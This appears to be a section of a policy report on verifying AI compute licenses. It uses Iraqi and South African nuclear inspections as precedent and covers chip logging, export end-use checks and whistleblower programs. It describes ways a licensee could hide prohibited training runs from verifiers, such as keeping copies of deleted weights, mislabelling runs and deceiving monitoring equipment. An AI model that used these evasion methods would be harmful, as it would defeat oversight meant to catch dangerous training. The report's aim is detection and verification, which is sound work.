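During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, and the declared material was where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at undeclared sites elsewhere. The routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared facilities, so inspectors could correctly conclude that no declared material was missing while Iraq was trying to build a bomb.

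After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to disclose its banned weapons programs and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In June 1991, an inspection team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The next month, Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium. In September, inspectors found weapons documents in Baghdad and refused to give them back, so Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days.

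Even with these powers, inspectors didn't uncover everything. They had been searching Iraq for more than four years when Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programs, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents and admitted that in 1990 it had begun a crash program to make a bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA inspection, which it planned to divert between the agency's visits.

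In October 1997, the IAEA told the Security Council that it saw no indication that Iraq could still produce meaningful amounts of weapons material. It also warned that some uncertainty is unavoidable when inspectors try to show that easily hidden things are absent, and that governments would have to decide how much to accept.

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported 218 inspections at 141 sites and no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. Their own investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended the program in 1991 and not restarted it.

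The inspectors had been right, but they couldn't persuade governments that already distrusted Iraq. Iraq had made this harder by secretly destroying banned weapons and equipment in 1991, and it often lacked the records to prove they were gone. A licensee that deleted a prohibited model before confessing would face the same difficulty.

| | South Africa | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Every location inspectors requested, at the government's invitation | Any site after April 1991, often against resistance |
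| Records | Production records back to the mid-1970s; most classified weapons documents destroyed | Files seized in 1991 and documents released after the 1995 defection |
| Time | Nearly two years to reconcile the highly enriched uranium | More than six years to the 1997 finding |
| What inspectors missed at first | The weapons program, until the president announced it | Enrichment before 1991, and the crash program until 1995 |

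South Africa later gave inspectors more access than the law required. *Statement by A S. Minty, Governor for South Africa* mentions access "any time, any place" and dates the country's signature of the Additional Protocol to September 2002. The formal route to the broader conclusion therefore did not open until eleven years after the first declaration.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

The inspectors in South Africa could check old records against uranium that still existed. They measured many samples, and every kilogram had to be somewhere. Training leaves no such material to measure, so unless someone recorded the work at the time, a chip used for training looks the same afterward as one used to serve customers.

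A model produced by prohibited training is as hard to find as the training itself. Workers made the Kalahari test shafts useless by filling them with sand and reinforced concrete while inspectors watched. The two sides had agreed that reopening the shafts had to be harder or more expensive than digging new ones. No such standard works for a trained model, because the licensee can delete the weights in front of an inspector and keep a copy on a drive. Failing to find a prohibited model is also weak evidence that none exists.

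A chip verifier would also have less time to catch a violation than nuclear inspectors do. South Africa began producing highly enriched uranium in January 1978 and had enough for its first device in the second half of 1979. The example fleet could perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so an investigation that took as long as the one in South Africa would end long after the model was in use.

Chip verifiers could have one advantage over the inspectors in South Africa, who had to judge whether logs from the 1970s had been falsified. Hashes taken by a chip or network tap during a training run make later changes to the record detectable, but the equipment has to be in place before the run starts. Without it, a right to inspect old records would be far less useful to a chip verifier than it was in South Africa.

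The license should therefore specify which records the licensee must keep and for how long. Hashes take up almost no space. At Shavit's rate of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, the example fleet would produce 10,000 hashes a day, which at 32 bytes each comes to about 117 MB a year. The weights needed to interpret the hashes take up far more space, so a short retention period could leave the verifier with proof that a job existed but no way to identify it.

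### What US end-use checks can observe

BIS already visits some foreign buyers. In a pre-license check, an official checks whether the buyer exists and has a plausible use for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an official checks on site whether the goods arrived, whether the approved buyer still has them, and whether their use fits the license. Export control officers posted abroad carry out many of these checks, and other embassy staff and agents from the United States also take part.

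The host government can hinder checks. In China, BIS has to arrange visits through the commerce ministry. Under a policy it announced in October 2022, BIS can add a buyer to its Unverified List, which restricts trade with that buyer, if the host government prevents a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the buyer to the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a license.

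The 676 checks in the inspector general's audit averaged 338 a year over fiscal years 2022 and 2023. They predate the 2026 chip rules, so they don't show how many AI data centers BIS could inspect now. By comparison, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. Unlike a standard end-use check, the cameras and seals provide evidence about the weeks between visits.

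An officer in a data center can compare serial numbers with the license, see whether the servers are running and ask who rents them. These checks mostly show that the hardware is present, and even that evidence can be false, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case showed. The officer could also look at a list of current jobs, but a prohibited training run may be listed as fine-tuning or customer service. Nothing visible in the room shows how much computation has already gone into a model.

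A visit may also miss a prohibited run. If the example fleet spent 29 days of a year on one, a single visit on a random day would have an 8 percent chance of falling during it. Four independent visits would raise that to 28 percent, and the officer would still have to recognize the run. End-use checks can support an inventory, but officers would need snapshot logs, records of computations that could be rerun, or readings from permanent sensors to learn how the chips were used.

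### How many people know about a training run

Large training runs need people, and some of them may reveal undeclared activity. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three prominent models.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies defined contributors differently, and the lists probably omit people such as maintenance workers and suppliers' staff. Not everyone on the lists would know that a run broke a license. An engineer who improves the software that feeds data to the chips may not know how long the run lasts or what the licensee told the verifier.

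The number of potential witnesses depends on how the licensee cheats. If it misdescribes a training run on declared chips, the people most likely to know are the researchers, the managers who ordered the run and anyone who helped deceive the monitoring equipment. If it builds a hidden data center, construction crews, security guards, power suppliers, and purchasing and finance staff may also know. Insiders are thus most useful for detecting unmonitored hardware, where technical checks are weakest.

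Tampering with chips could involve another small group, hardware security specialists. One researcher in the field told Baker and colleagues that the United States had perhaps 100 to 200 such people, including graduate students. Another estimated that Europe had at least 200. A verifier could contact most of the leading specialists and give them a safe way to report any request to extract keys from AI chips, but this wouldn't reach those working secretly for a government.

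### Making it safe to talk

An anonymous web form is not enough if the employer watches its staff or controls their computers. Baker and colleagues propose that the licensee regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building secured by the verifier. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't identify a whistleblower by a long visit. The verifier would also check that the licensee had sent the right people, for example by reviewing their publications and testing whether they had the knowledge their jobs required.

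Employees also need to know what their employer has declared. Someone who worked on a large run in March may see nothing wrong until they learn that the employer declared those chips as serving customers. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read the relevant declarations on a supervised computer that neither the employer's nor the verifier's representative can see. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose. An employee could describe a violation and say where to look for evidence, but not hand over code or weights.

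Rewards could encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information helps collect, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Because large rewards also attract false accusations, Baker and colleagues propose paying only when the verifier can independently confirm the claim. They also mention asylum, which may matter more than money to someone reporting on a state-owned company.

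Interviews can help even when nobody intends to reveal anything, because people telling a false story may contradict one another or the records. Suppose 20 of a licensee's 300 technical staff know about a prohibited run and the verifier interviews 30 people at random. The chance of interviewing at least one person who knows is about 89 percent. But if each interviewee who knows has only a 10 percent chance of giving something away, the chance of learning about the run is about 18 percent. More reliable lie detection would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

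### Why silence is weak evidence

If 287 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the verifier has a 94 percent chance of hearing from at least one. With 85 people the chance is 57 percent, and with 20 it is 18 percent. A licensee can therefore make a report much less likely by telling fewer people. Baker and colleagues expect AI to make this easier as it takes over more of the engineering, although data centers would still need some human staff.

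The larger problem is that people's decisions to talk are not independent. A state can choose loyal employees, watch them, threaten their families and treat disclosure as treason. If these measures work on one person, they will probably work on most of the others. South Africa developed nuclear weapons from 1974 to 1989 at several sites run by state organizations, and its government still chose when to tell the IAEA.

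The chance that no employee would report a violation can outweigh all other evidence, as can the chance that the licensee has disabled a sensor. With a 94 percent chance of hearing about a violation, a year without a report would lower a 20 percent suspicion of cheating to about 1 percent. If there is also a 70 percent chance that a cheating licensee's staff are all too frightened or loyal to talk, the same year without a report lowers it only to about 15 percent. More employees in the program wouldn't help, because the state controls them too.

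An insider's report can be useful evidence of undeclared activity even where the absence of reports is almost no evidence of compliance. Kamel's defection led to documents that inspectors had failed to find in four years, and a tip led the South African team to the Kalahari site. In each case inspectors could follow up with documents or a visit. A license that creates a whistleblower program should therefore also give the verifier the right to inspect any place an employee names, before the licensee has time to empty it.
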